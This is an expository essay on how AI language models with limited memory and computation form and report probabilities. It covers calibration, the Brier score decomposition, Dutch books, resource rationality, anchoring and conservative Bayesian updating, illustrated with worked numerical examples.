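# Beliefs and Uncertainty Reports in AI Systems with Limited Memory and Computation

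## Calibration, coherence and three kinds of limit

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It stores what it learned in training in a fixed number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and spends a limited amount of computation on each answer. People who use these models often want a probability along with the answer. A doctor might act on a diagnosis at 95% but order another test at 60%. How far anyone should trust that probability is partly an empirical question. It is also a theoretical one, because the standard theory of uncertainty describes a reasoner with unlimited memory and time, which no language model comes close to having.

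The basic unit of the theory is the credence, a degree of belief in a claim from 0 to 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Philosophers dispute whether a language model has credences in the full sense, but the definitions below require only a number for each claim.

Suppose someone puts three questions to the same model and asks for a probability each time.

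- Is a certain 13-digit number the ISBN of a real book?
- Is the 87,653rd digit of pi a 7?
- A coin toss picked one of two urns, the first with 70% red balls and the second with 30%. Four draws, with the ball going back each time, gave three reds and a blue. Was it the first urn?

The model may well be unsure, or wrong, about all three. The reasons differ.

### Memory, computation and access

An ISBN starts with 978 or 979 and ends with a check digit, so simple arithmetic exposes many fakes. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to tell 10,000 real ISBNs from fakes that arithmetic can't expose. Each fake had a genuine four-digit prefix, eight random digits and a correct check digit, so the model could separate the two groups only by storing something about the real numbers. Storage is limited. *How much do language models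 memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the range of existing estimates. A trillion parameters would then hold a few trillion bits, but as Guo and Li point out, arbitrary facts compete for that space with grammar, reasoning and everything else that does more to improve the model's predictions.

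The digit of pi is a different case because a model does not need to have stored it. The definition of pi fixes the digit, and a short program can compute it. A model that can run code will have the answer in seconds, but one that must answer at once can do no better than a credence of about 0.1 for each possible digit. *Logical Induction* (2016), the source of the example, contrasts this with ordinary uncertainty about the world, because thinking longer can and should change the credence even without a new observation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that, as far as its authors know, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the n-th digit better than chance in less than O(n) time, that is, in a number of steps that grows more slowly than n.

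The philosopher Ian Hacking took this old difficulty from the statistician L. J. Savage, who observed that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or if that would lead to paradox.

In the urn question, memory and computation hardly matter. Everything relevant is in the prompt, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence on new evidence, needs one line of arithmetic. Three reds and a blue are about 5.4 times as likely from the first urn as from the second, so the credence should be about 84%. If the model writes 70%, it may have revised too little. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested moved less than the rule requires,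 for reasons it could not identify. The other possibility is that the model has limited access to its own state. Something inside it does track the 84%, and would show up if the model had to bet, but the process that writes out the number does not use it properly.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, separate these two failures. An agent may accurately report a miscalibrated belief, or it may state a probability that doesn't reflect what governs its decisions. To test for the second failure, they asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability captured all the information the model used, knowing the decision as well wouldn't help an observer predict the true diagnosis. It did help, but only a little for the strongest models.

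It is still unclear how a model could have access to its own state. An accurate self-description doesn't prove that it does. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own state. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined two well-known kinds of introspection test. In the first, models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, but classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In the second, models must detect tampering with their internal states, but they could not reliably tell it from a manipulated input. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites some evidence for introspection from an experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which a model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical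 situations better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey calls the overall results mixed, which seems fair.

The three limits need different remedies. A model can look up the ISBN in a library catalogue and calculate the digit with more computing time, but neither remedy helps a model that has the right credence about the urn and reports the wrong one.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

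A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that 70% of the claims given a probability of 70% are true. Calibration can only be assessed over many claims, and it is easy to achieve on its own. Someone who knows that half of a set of claims are true can be perfectly calibrated by assigning 50% to each, but this forecaster lacks resolution, which is how well the probabilities separate true claims from false ones.

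The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of each claim and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the true probability. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being true. The expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90%, and 0.30 for stating 100%. Without the square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,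 and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, as is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

Two very different forecasters can get the same average Brier score. Suppose half of 100 claims are true. Forecaster A assigns 50% to every claim and scores 0.25 on each. Forecaster B assigns 90% to fifty claims, of which 35 are true, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 15 are true. B therefore leans the right way on 70 claims, scoring 0.01 on each, and the wrong way on 30, scoring 0.81 on each. B's average is also 0.25.

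The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take the score apart. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, slightly adapted, group the forecasts by their stated value P. Let w be the share of all forecasts that fall in a group, f the fraction of that group's claims that are true, and b the fraction true overall. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

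- reliability = the sum over groups of w(f − P)²
- resolution = the sum over groups of w(f − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

The first term, reliability, has a misleading name because it measures miscalibration, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a reliability of zero. The uncertainty term depends only on the claims. For B, reliability is (0.7 − 0.9)² = 0.04 in the upper group and also 0.04 in the lower, and resolution is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04.

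| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B restated: 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

B's forecasts are informative but overconfident, and the two effects on its score happen to cancel. Replacing B's 90% with 70% and its 10% with 30% lowers the score to 0.21 without adding any information about individual claims. Siegert's version of the split defines reliability as the score of the forecasts as issued minus their score after such a correction, and resolution as the corrected forecasts' improvement over always stating the overall frequency, as A does.

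Zhu and Ebert conclude that in weather forecasting, statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. Learning the correction requires a record of past forecasts showing that B's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and the correction carries over to new claims only if they resemble the old ones.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split from the Brier score to proper scores in general. A and B tie under the Brier score, but under log loss, with natural logarithms, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.76, because log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily. B would score 0.61 if it restated its forecasts as 70% and 30%.

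### Coherence and Dutch books

Coherence, unlike calibration, concerns how credences relate to one another rather than to the world. A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. If a model gives 0.75 to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd and 0.30 to the claim that it is even, its credences are incoherent, because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

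The traditional argument that this is a defect uses bets. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, which uses the same two numbers, an agent pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if a claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105 to get $100 back and loses $5 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti, who made the argument famous in the 1930s, called credences open to a Dutch book "incoherent", as the encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. The size of the guaranteed loss can measure how incoherent they are.

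One objection to the betting argument is that credences need not go with a willingness to bet. A person who hates gambling may refuse a good bet on something she is sure of, and a language model has no money to lose. A second argument relies only on accuracy. Credences of 0.75 in odd and 0.30 in even have a total squared error of 0.1525 if the digit is odd and 1.0525 if it is even. The coherent credences 0.725 and 0.275 give 0.15125 and 1.05125, which are slightly lower in both cases. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones with a lower total squared error whatever the facts are.

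Coherence is a weak demand in that it allows poor calibration. Forecaster B, who says 90% far too often, could give exactly 10% to the denial of every such claim and be perfectly coherent. But coherence is also very demanding, because probability theory requires credence 1 in every logical truth. A fully coherent reasoner would therefore already know the digit.

### KL divergence

Storage is measured in bits, so it helps to measure errors in bits too. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same.

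If claims are true 70% of the time and a forecaster says 90%, the KL divergence is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.1), or about 0.22 bits. That is 0.15 nats, which is the difference between 0.76 and 0.61 above, the amount B lost under log loss by overstating. The penalty for miscalibration under log loss is therefore a KL divergence. The order of the two probabilities matters, because if the claims were true 90% of the time and the forecaster said 70%, the divergence would be 0.17 bits.

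Guo and Li use the same quantity to measure how much memory a model needs. Suppose a model accepts every real ISBN on its list and, by mistake, one fake in eight. The divergence between its answers on real ISBNs and on fakes is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. When real ISBNs are rare among the possible ones, this is also the minimum the model must store for each real ISBN. It would need about 10 bits per real ISBN to accept only one fake in a thousand.

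### Base models and post-training

Developers make a language model in two stages. They first train a network to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. The penalty at this stage is log loss, a proper scoring rule, so training rewards the model for putting the right probabilities on the possible continuations.

In post-training, developers then turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model by training it on examples of good answers, human preferences between answers, or tasks with checkable solutions. The rewards at this stage mostly concern whether the answer is good, and need not be proper scoring rules. Yamin and colleagues mention that fine-tuning or preference optimization might lead a model to write out systematically distorted probabilities. The percentage that an assistant writes in a sentence is its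 stated confidence, which is distinct from the probability that the network assigns to a token. Users usually see only the stated confidence.

### The two questions

A model with limited memory and computation, and imperfect access to its own state, cannot have fully coherent beliefs, as the digit of pi example shows, but it may still have beliefs coherent enough to report usefully. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model about the same case in 16 different wordings, some requesting a probability and others a decision. For the most capable models, a single number inferred for each case was enough to predict most of the answers, and the probabilities the models wrote out were a fairly good measure of that number.

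The other question is whether systematic miscalibration can be a rational response to those limits. Resource rationality, the view that minds use the methods that work best given the resources those methods require, gives some reason to think so. But the Brier example casts doubt on this. Forecaster A knows next to nothing and is perfectly calibrated, so ignorance alone doesn't justify miscalibration, and B could improve its score by 0.04 with a one-line correction. If miscalibration is ever rational, then either the correction takes more resources than the improvement is worth, or the forecaster has a goal other than a good score. Which of these, if either, is true of language models?

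## What resource rationality claims about errors

People repeatedly make certain mistakes, such as staying too close to the first number that comes to mind, and they are often surer of an answer than they should be. Psychologists who catalogued these biases from the 1970s onwards mostly took them for failures of rationality. Resource rationality offers the alternative explanation that some of these errors persist because avoiding them would take more time and effort than the improvement is worth. The same explanation might apply to language models.

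### From satisficing to metareasoning

In classical decision theory, a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The economist Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that people often can't do this. His example was chess, where finding the best move would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ continuations (Lieder, 2017, *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*).

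Simon suggested that people "satisfice" instead, taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second one pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the remaining five.

This leaves open how good is good enough. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a general criterion of maximizing expected utility after accounting for the losses from deliberation. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz turned this into a research programme in 1987, while working on medical expert systems. His *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* splits the value of a computation into what the better information is worth for the decision and what is lost in getting it, mainly through delay.

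His main example is a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe. A program estimates the probability that the patient has a condition that needs costly treatment, and the estimate becomes more precise the longer the program runs. Discounted for the delay, the value of the answer rises to a peak and then falls. The program should stop at the peak, even though it could still improve the estimate. If the patient's oxygen suddenly drops, delay becomes more harmful, and a cruder method that gives a usable answer sooner may be the better choice.

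A program that chooses case by case how long to compute, and by what method, is doing metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. This choice also takes time, and Horvitz notes that without some fixed limit on metareasoning there would be an infinite regress.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, add that choosing the best computation is often harder than the original problem. Their solution, published in 1995, was to stop asking for the best deliberation in each case and ask instead for the best program. A given machine M can run only certain programs. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of running program l on that machine in the environments E that it will face. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

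l* = the program l, among those M can run, that maximizes V(l, M, E)

In chess, a perfectly rational player would always choose the best move in the time available, but no program on a personal computer can do that. A program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Only finitely many programs fit into eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one it is, but its existence means that a real machine could meet the standard of bounded optimality.

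The best program may include some metareasoning if the benefit outweighs the computation it uses, or it may be a fixed routine that never checks whether to compute for longer. Horvitz had used the term "bounded optimality" in 1987 for a system that picks the most valuable of its available strategies. The definition on his web page, *Bounded optimality*, is closer to Russell and Subramanian's because it concerns the design of a whole system for the range of challenges it will meet.

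Both ideas apply to language models. A model that answers at once runs a routine that training selected, while a reasoning model that controls how long it reasons does a kind of metareasoning. In either case, a single answer may come too early even if the routine that produced it is the best one overall.

### The formula

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to the human mind. Let H be the set of methods that a given brain can run. The resource-rational method is

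h* = the method h in H that maximizes (expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation)

A method may produce a decision, a judgement or a revised belief. The burden of using it depends on how long it takes, how much of the brain's capacity it uses, and what else that capacity could have been used for.

Russell and Subramanian prove that when each unit of running time lowers a decision's value by a fixed amount c, the best program consists of the single procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the expected quality of its decision and t is its running time. Suppose a quick method has a quality of 0.70 and takes one second, and a careful one has a quality of 0.80 and takes five. The careful method is better if c is less than 0.025 per second. If c is higher, the quick method is the rational choice, even though it makes more mistakes.

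An error can also come from the limits of H. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that the brain's basic operations might include counting and recalling but not applying Bayes' rule. They also relax the formula, because nobody knows the true environment. A method only has to be the best given the information a person has from experience and evolution, so it may do badly in a laboratory task unlike everyday life.

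Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a way of building models, and explicitly not as a finished standard for judging people. The researcher describes the problem and its ideal solution, assumes a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, derives the best method, compares it with what people do, and revises the assumptions if the match is poor.

### How many samples are worth taking

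*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) gives the clearest worked example. It starts from an experiment in which people heard that a cake had been in the oven for 45 minutes and guessed its total baking time. The median guess was close to that of an ideal Bayesian forecaster who knew the real distribution of baking times. But individual guesses were spread across the whole distribution, as if each person had thought of only one or two cakes.

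Is that a bad way to decide? Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Given everything she knows, one of them has a probability p of being the right choice, where p is at least 50%. An ideal reasoner would always pick that one and be right with probability p. The driver instead imagines k scenarios, each of which favours the more probable route with probability p, and goes with the majority. If q is the chance that the majority favours that route, she is right with probability

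qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

When p = 70%, she is right 58% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, and almost the ideal 70% with 101. But she doesn't know p in advance. If every value from 50% to 100% is equally likely, averaging the formula over p gives an accuracy of 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)) for any odd k, which approaches 75% as k grows.

To account for time, suppose a right decision earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and carrying out a decision takes as long as drawing ten samples.

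| Samples | Right decisions | Time per decision | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 50.0% | 10 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 11 | 0.061 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 13 | 0.054 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 111 | 0.007 |

The first sample adds about 17 percentage points, while the next hundred together add only 8 and make each decision take ten times as long. A driver who faces a long series of such choices does best by imagining one scenario and acting on it.

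The best number of samples depends on the ratio of acting time to sampling time. By the same formula, a random guess beats a single sample if the ratio is below 3 (Vul and colleagues put this threshold at 2), and three samples beat one only if it is above 39. Even at a ratio of 1,000, the best number is only 17. If a wrong decision loses as much as a right one earns, three samples beat one above a ratio of 9. More flexible rules, such as stopping as soon as one option is far enough ahead, do slightly better but use about as few samples.

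This account assumes that mistakes do little harm and that there is always another decision to make, so it is a poor guide for a surgeon deciding whether to operate.

### Anchoring as stopping early

Vul and colleagues also assume that each sample comes from the correct probability distribution. For a hard problem, producing even one such sample may take thousands of steps. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, by Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, works out what happens when someone stops sooner, and uses the result to explain anchoring, a well-known bias.

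In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the African share of United Nations members was above or below the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the share. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had stopped on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from an anchor and adjust it too little. An anchor can also come from memory. Someone who doesn't know how long Mars takes to orbit the Sun may start from Earth's 365 days and work upwards.

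In the resource-rational model, the thinker repeatedly considers a small random change to the current estimate. If the new value is more probable than the current one, she accepts it. If it is less probable, she accepts it with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the current value's. This procedure is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. After enough steps the starting point, or anchor, no longer matters, but until then the estimate is biased towards it. On average this bias shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, so the early steps reduce it the most.

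Suppose the estimate starts 100 days too low, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap. The first step reduces the error by 20 days, the fourth by about 10, the seventh by about 5 and the eighth by about 4. If the effort of a step outweighs any improvement smaller than 5 days, the thinker should stop after seven steps, with an estimate that is still 21 days too low. If it outweighs any improvement smaller than 10 days, she should stop after four, with an estimate 41 days too low.

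If the bias after i steps is M × rⁱ and each step costs c, the total cost is lowest when the remaining bias is about c / log(1/r). Doubling the cost of a step therefore roughly doubles the bias a rational thinker should accept. In the simulations, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a wide range of costs, whereas statisticians typically run the same algorithm for thousands of steps.

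Lieder and colleagues tested the model on published answers to six questions like the one about Mars. The predicted and actual adjustments correlated at about 0.95, but the researchers had estimated the model's penalty for each step from the same answers. Somewhat better evidence came from a second set of answers, for which some people had to keep an eight-letter string in mind while estimating. The best-fitting penalty was 0.31 for these people and 0.18 for people without the extra task, as one would expect if the penalty measures mental effort.

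A more direct test is to use payment to set the costs of time and error. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) asked people online to predict when a traveller would get on a bus, given the timetable, past departures and the time he reached the stop. Depending on the round, participants lost 30 points per second, 10 points per unit of error, both, or neither, and their points were converted into a small bonus. The first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, let them use their own anchor. The second, with 43, supplied an anchor by first asking whether the traveller would leave before or after a certain time.

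The table gives the adjustment as a share of the distance from the anchor to the actual departure time.

| What cost points | Own anchor | Supplied anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

As the model predicts, people adjusted most when only errors were penalized and least when only time was. The average prediction also rose from about 10 minutes with a low anchor to 12 with a high one.

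The amount of adjustment in each condition is harder to interpret than the differences between conditions. A computer drew the departure times partly at random, so even an ideal forecaster's predictions would vary less than the true times and would look insufficiently adjusted by this measure. People who lost points only for time should have clicked anywhere immediately, yet their predictions still followed the actual departures to some extent. So people responded to the penalties in the right direction, but the experiment doesn't show that they found the optimum. With only two levels of each penalty, it also can't rule out that people simply switch between a fast mode and a slow one.

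Earlier experiments had mostly found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce their bias toward an anchor supplied by the experimenter. One later set of experiments found that payment does reduce the bias when people know which direction to adjust. Lieder argues that a single model in which adjustment takes time can explain both results.

### Objections and replies

Critics most often complain that researchers can excuse any error by appealing to mental effort that nobody has measured. If people adjust too little, researchers can say that thinking took a lot of effort, and if people adjust a lot, that it took little. The complaint has some merit. The Mars study inferred the effort from the same errors that the effort was supposed to explain, and under Lieder and Griffiths' procedure, researchers revise their assumptions when a prediction fails.

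But experimenters can set or measure costs separately, as in the bus study, and this sometimes shows that the theory is wrong. Lieder and Griffiths themselves report a study by Holmes and Cohen in which people making a long series of quick perceptual judgements collected more evidence before deciding than would have earned them the most per unit of time. A defender could explain this with another cost, such as a dislike of being wrong, but someone would then have to measure that too.

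Stopping early leaves an estimate between the starting point and the right answer. People short of time should therefore respond too weakly to evidence, as research on conservative updating has found they often do, but they should not on average move away from the right answer. The size–weight illusion is an error in the wrong direction. When someone lifts two boxes of equal weight but different size, the smaller one feels heavier. Experience suggests that bigger things are heavier, so a Bayesian compromise between that expectation and the sensation would make the bigger box feel slightly heavier.

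Some reversals are only sampling noise. In the urn question, the evidence supports a credence of 84% in the first urn, so a person who takes one sample from that credence will pick the second urn 16% of the time. These mistakes become rarer with more samples, but the illusion persists however often people lift the boxes. Researchers have also built more elaborate Bayesian models of the illusion, in which the brain weighs hypotheses about the boxes' densities. These models may be right, but they attribute the illusion to the problem the brain is solving rather than to a shortage of time or effort.

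A third difficulty is finding the best method. The computer scientist Sanmay Das points out that designing a provably bounded-optimal agent will typically be impossible, because the design problem is intractable. It is also unclear which set of problems the agent should be optimal for. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people never have to solve this problem themselves, because evolution, development and learning have already mostly solved it. They accept that these processes are also limited, so we shouldn't expect the resulting heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. This reply seems fair, but it weakens the claim from "the best available method" to "a fairly good method for the conditions in which it developed". In language models, training plays the role that evolution, development and learning play in people.

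Finally, approximate Bayesian reasoning may be the wrong family of models. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that a simple heuristic, in which each person knows only a few cases, could account for predictions like those about the cake. They would have called a model with 20 samples per person Bayesian, but two samples were enough, and they regarded a two-sample model as a different theory. Vul and colleagues reply that using very few samples is the best strategy, given the time each one takes.

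The two accounts predict much the same answers as long as the stakes and the time each sample takes stay the same. Their predictions differ when the stakes change, because someone who balances accuracy against time should take more samples for a bigger prize, while a person with a fixed rule of thumb would not.

### Four marks of a resource-rational error

These disputes suggest what to check before calling an error resource-rational, in a person or in a language model.

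1. Someone has measured the scarce resource independently. The error can't be the only evidence for the limit.
2. The error has the shape that the limit predicts. Stopping early, for instance, should leave estimates leaning towards the anchor and not overshooting the answer.
3. The error shrinks as the resource grows. More time, more memory or a higher price on mistakes should all reduce it.
4. No cheaper method does better. If one does, the error is a waste of resources, however natural it may be.

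Anchoring meets the first three marks fairly well. In the bus experiments, payments set the cost of time, the bias was in the predicted direction, and it shrank when errors cost more. The fourth mark is largely untested, because a model can fit people's behavior even if a less demanding method would have served them better. Forecaster B fails only the fourth, because restating 90% as 70% improves the score with almost no extra computation.

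### Good methods and bad beliefs

A method can be the best available and still produce a belief that nobody should rely on. The driver who imagines one scenario earns the highest reward per unit of time in the table. Suppose a passenger asks how sure she is, and she answers with the share of her samples that favoured her choice. With one sample, that share is always 100%, although she is right only 67% of the time. With three samples, the average share is 83% and her accuracy is 70%. With 101 samples, the average share is 75.2% and her accuracy is 74.8%, so her overconfidence has almost disappeared.

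It therefore has the third mark but lacks the fourth. Laplace's formula adds 1 to the number of agreeing samples and 2 to the total before dividing. One sample out of one then gives 2/3, which is the one-sample driver's accuracy. Three out of three gives 80% and two out of three gives 60%, and both are again correct if all values of p are equally likely. (The Bayesian Sampler, a model of human probability judgements, uses a similar adjustment.) The correction needs no further samples, and it lowers the one-sample driver's Brier score from 0.33 to 0.22. Without it, she makes good decisions, but her probabilities are worse than those of someone who knows nothing and always says 50%, which would score 0.25.

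Her driving would not reveal the problem. Lieder and colleagues found in simulations that bias hardly affects yes-or-no predictions unless it pushes the probability across 50%. She would take the tunnel whether she thought it was 60% or 95% likely to be faster. If she uses the probability only to choose a route, working out an accurate one would be wasted effort. But if someone else relies on the number, as a doctor might rely on a language model's, its accuracy matters too, and a different method may be the most rational.

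## Updating on evidence when computation is costly

The driver who imagined a single scenario was too sure of her route. People who see evidence and then report a probability more often make the opposite mistake of changing their minds in the right direction but not far enough. Psychologists call this conservatism. In *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) attribute it to the resources that computation takes, and derive an exact rule for how someone with limited resources should revise a credence. Researchers can test the rule in a new way with language models, because they can control how much computation a model uses to answer.

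### Deriving the rule

Someone starts from a prior, her credences before the evidence comes in. Bayes' rule would take her to the posterior, the correct credences afterwards. Write q for the credences she actually ends up with. Zhu and colleagues assume that she picks the q that minimizes

KL(q‖posterior) + λ × KL(q‖prior)

The first term is the KL divergence of q from the posterior, which is the correct answer, so it measures inaccuracy. The second measures how far she has moved from her starting point, and λ is the penalty for each unit of movement. If λ is zero, thinking carries no penalty and she should move all the way to the posterior.

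Both divergences are averages over q, so together they equal the average, over q, of

(1 + λ) log q − log posterior − λ log prior

Apart from a constant, this is 1 + λ times the KL divergence of q from a single distribution, which is proportional to

posterior^(1/(1+λ)) × prior^(λ/(1+λ))

A KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions match, so this blend is the best q. The posterior is itself proportional to the prior times the likelihood (the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis). The prior therefore appears twice, with exponents that add up to 1, and the rule becomes

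q ∝ prior × likelihood^(1/(1+λ))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bayes' rule with a fractional exponent on the likelihood. Costly computation weakens the evidence and leaves the prior whole.

Suppose a coin toss picks one of two urns, and three draws each favour the first urn by 2 to 1. Together they favour it by 8 to 1, so the Bayesian credence is 8/9, or 89%. With an exponent of 0.47, a typical estimate for people, the odds shrink to 8^0.47, or about 2.7 to 1, and the credence is 73%. That exponent corresponds to a λ of about 1.13. The table compares three possible answers at this λ, in nats.

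| New credence | Inaccuracy | Cost of moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 73% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 89% (Bayes) | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Gershman's *The Bayesian brain* derives the same rule from a capacity limit. The person makes her beliefs as accurate as she can while moving, on average, no more than a fixed number of bits from her prior. λ is then the rate at which her accuracy would increase with capacity.

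The two versions differ when the evidence is strong. If λ is constant, the exponent is the same for one draw as for ten. If the limit instead applied to each update separately, a person starting at 50% might be unable to move past 73%. She would reach the right answer of 67% after a single draw, but she would stop at 73% whether she saw three favourable draws at once or thirty. People give evidence less weight when each item is more informative or when more items arrive, and Zhu and colleagues can reproduce this pattern by holding the total cost fixed.

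### Poker chips

Most of the data on people come from experiments with bookbags and poker chips. An experimenter picks one of two bags with different mixes of red and blue chips, draws some chips in front of the participants and asks how likely each bag is. Researchers then fit the equation

log posterior odds = α × log likelihood ratio + β × log prior odds

For a perfect Bayesian, α and β are both 1. The theory allows any α between 0 and 1 but requires β to be exactly 1. Zhu and colleagues tested this with data from a 2019 review by Benjamin. They averaged the regressions from eight papers and ran their own on 127 observations from four papers in which people updated repeatedly.

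| Data | Weight on the evidence (α) | Weight on the prior (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Published regressions | 0.47 (0.46 to 0.48) | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.91) |
| New regressions | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.36) | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.00) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. People clearly underweight the evidence. They also seem to underweight the prior a little, which the theory rules out. In the first row, the interval excludes 1.

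*The Bayesian brain* treats the prior's weight as close enough to 1 to ignore. That is reasonable for a single update, but the error compounds over a long sequence. Suppose a person sees ten draws that each favour the same urn by 2 to 1, and gives the evidence a weight of 0.47. If her prior's weight were 1, she would end up 96% confident in that urn. If it were 0.90, she would be 89% confident, and her first draw would count only 39% as much as her last. The paper's derivation does not account for this forgetting.

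The misfit may be partly statistical. The weighted average assumes that every paper estimates the same number, so its interval is too narrow if the true weights differ. In the repeated tasks, the prior is the person's own previous report, and random errors in that report would pull the estimate of β below 1. Still, the prior's weight, β, is the more informative test, since almost any explanation of conservatism predicts an α below 1.

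Zhu and colleagues also reanalyse two studies in which older children and adults gave Bayesian answers more often than younger children. Their model reproduces this trend if the cost of computation falls with age. But they chose the costs themselves and did not measure them separately, so this shows only that the theory can fit the trend.

### Rival explanations

People may not trust the chips as evidence. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect of distrust in an urn game, where a language model receives a report about a chip from a simulated reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time. The model is not given this figure, so it has to estimate how reliable the report is.

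If two-thirds of the chips in the first urn are red and one-third in the second, a red chip favours the first urn by 2 to 1. The reporter says "red" 60% of the time if the chip came from the first urn and 40% if it came from the second, so a report of red favours the first urn by only 1.5 to 1. If the reporter were right just over 74% of the time, three reports of red would make a perfect Bayesian 73% confident in the first urn. An exponent of 0.47 gives the same answer, so this result can arise without any penalty for computation.

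Distrust also leads people to discount strong evidence more than weak evidence. They would treat a chip that favours one urn by 9 to 1 as favouring it by about 2.3 to 1, equivalent to an exponent of 0.37. Both explanations therefore fit the finding that people discount informative chips more. Other possible explanations are that people misjudge the likelihoods, have trouble combining several pieces of information, or avoid writing down extreme numbers. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) adds the emotional value of a belief to a similar model, with one parameter for conservatism and another for the weight on the likelihood.

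An experiment could separate the effects of limited computation from those of distrust by independently varying how long people have to think and how reliable the draws are. Regressions on existing data can't separate them, so conservatism in people doesn't meet the first criterion for a resource-rational error, which is that the scarce resource is measured independently.

### Does the cost term assume the result?

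A sceptic could object that Zhu and colleagues build conservatism into their theory by penalizing distance from the prior, which moves the best answer nearer to it. The derivation adds the exact form of the compromise, including the weight of 1 on the prior, but the data fit that part less well.

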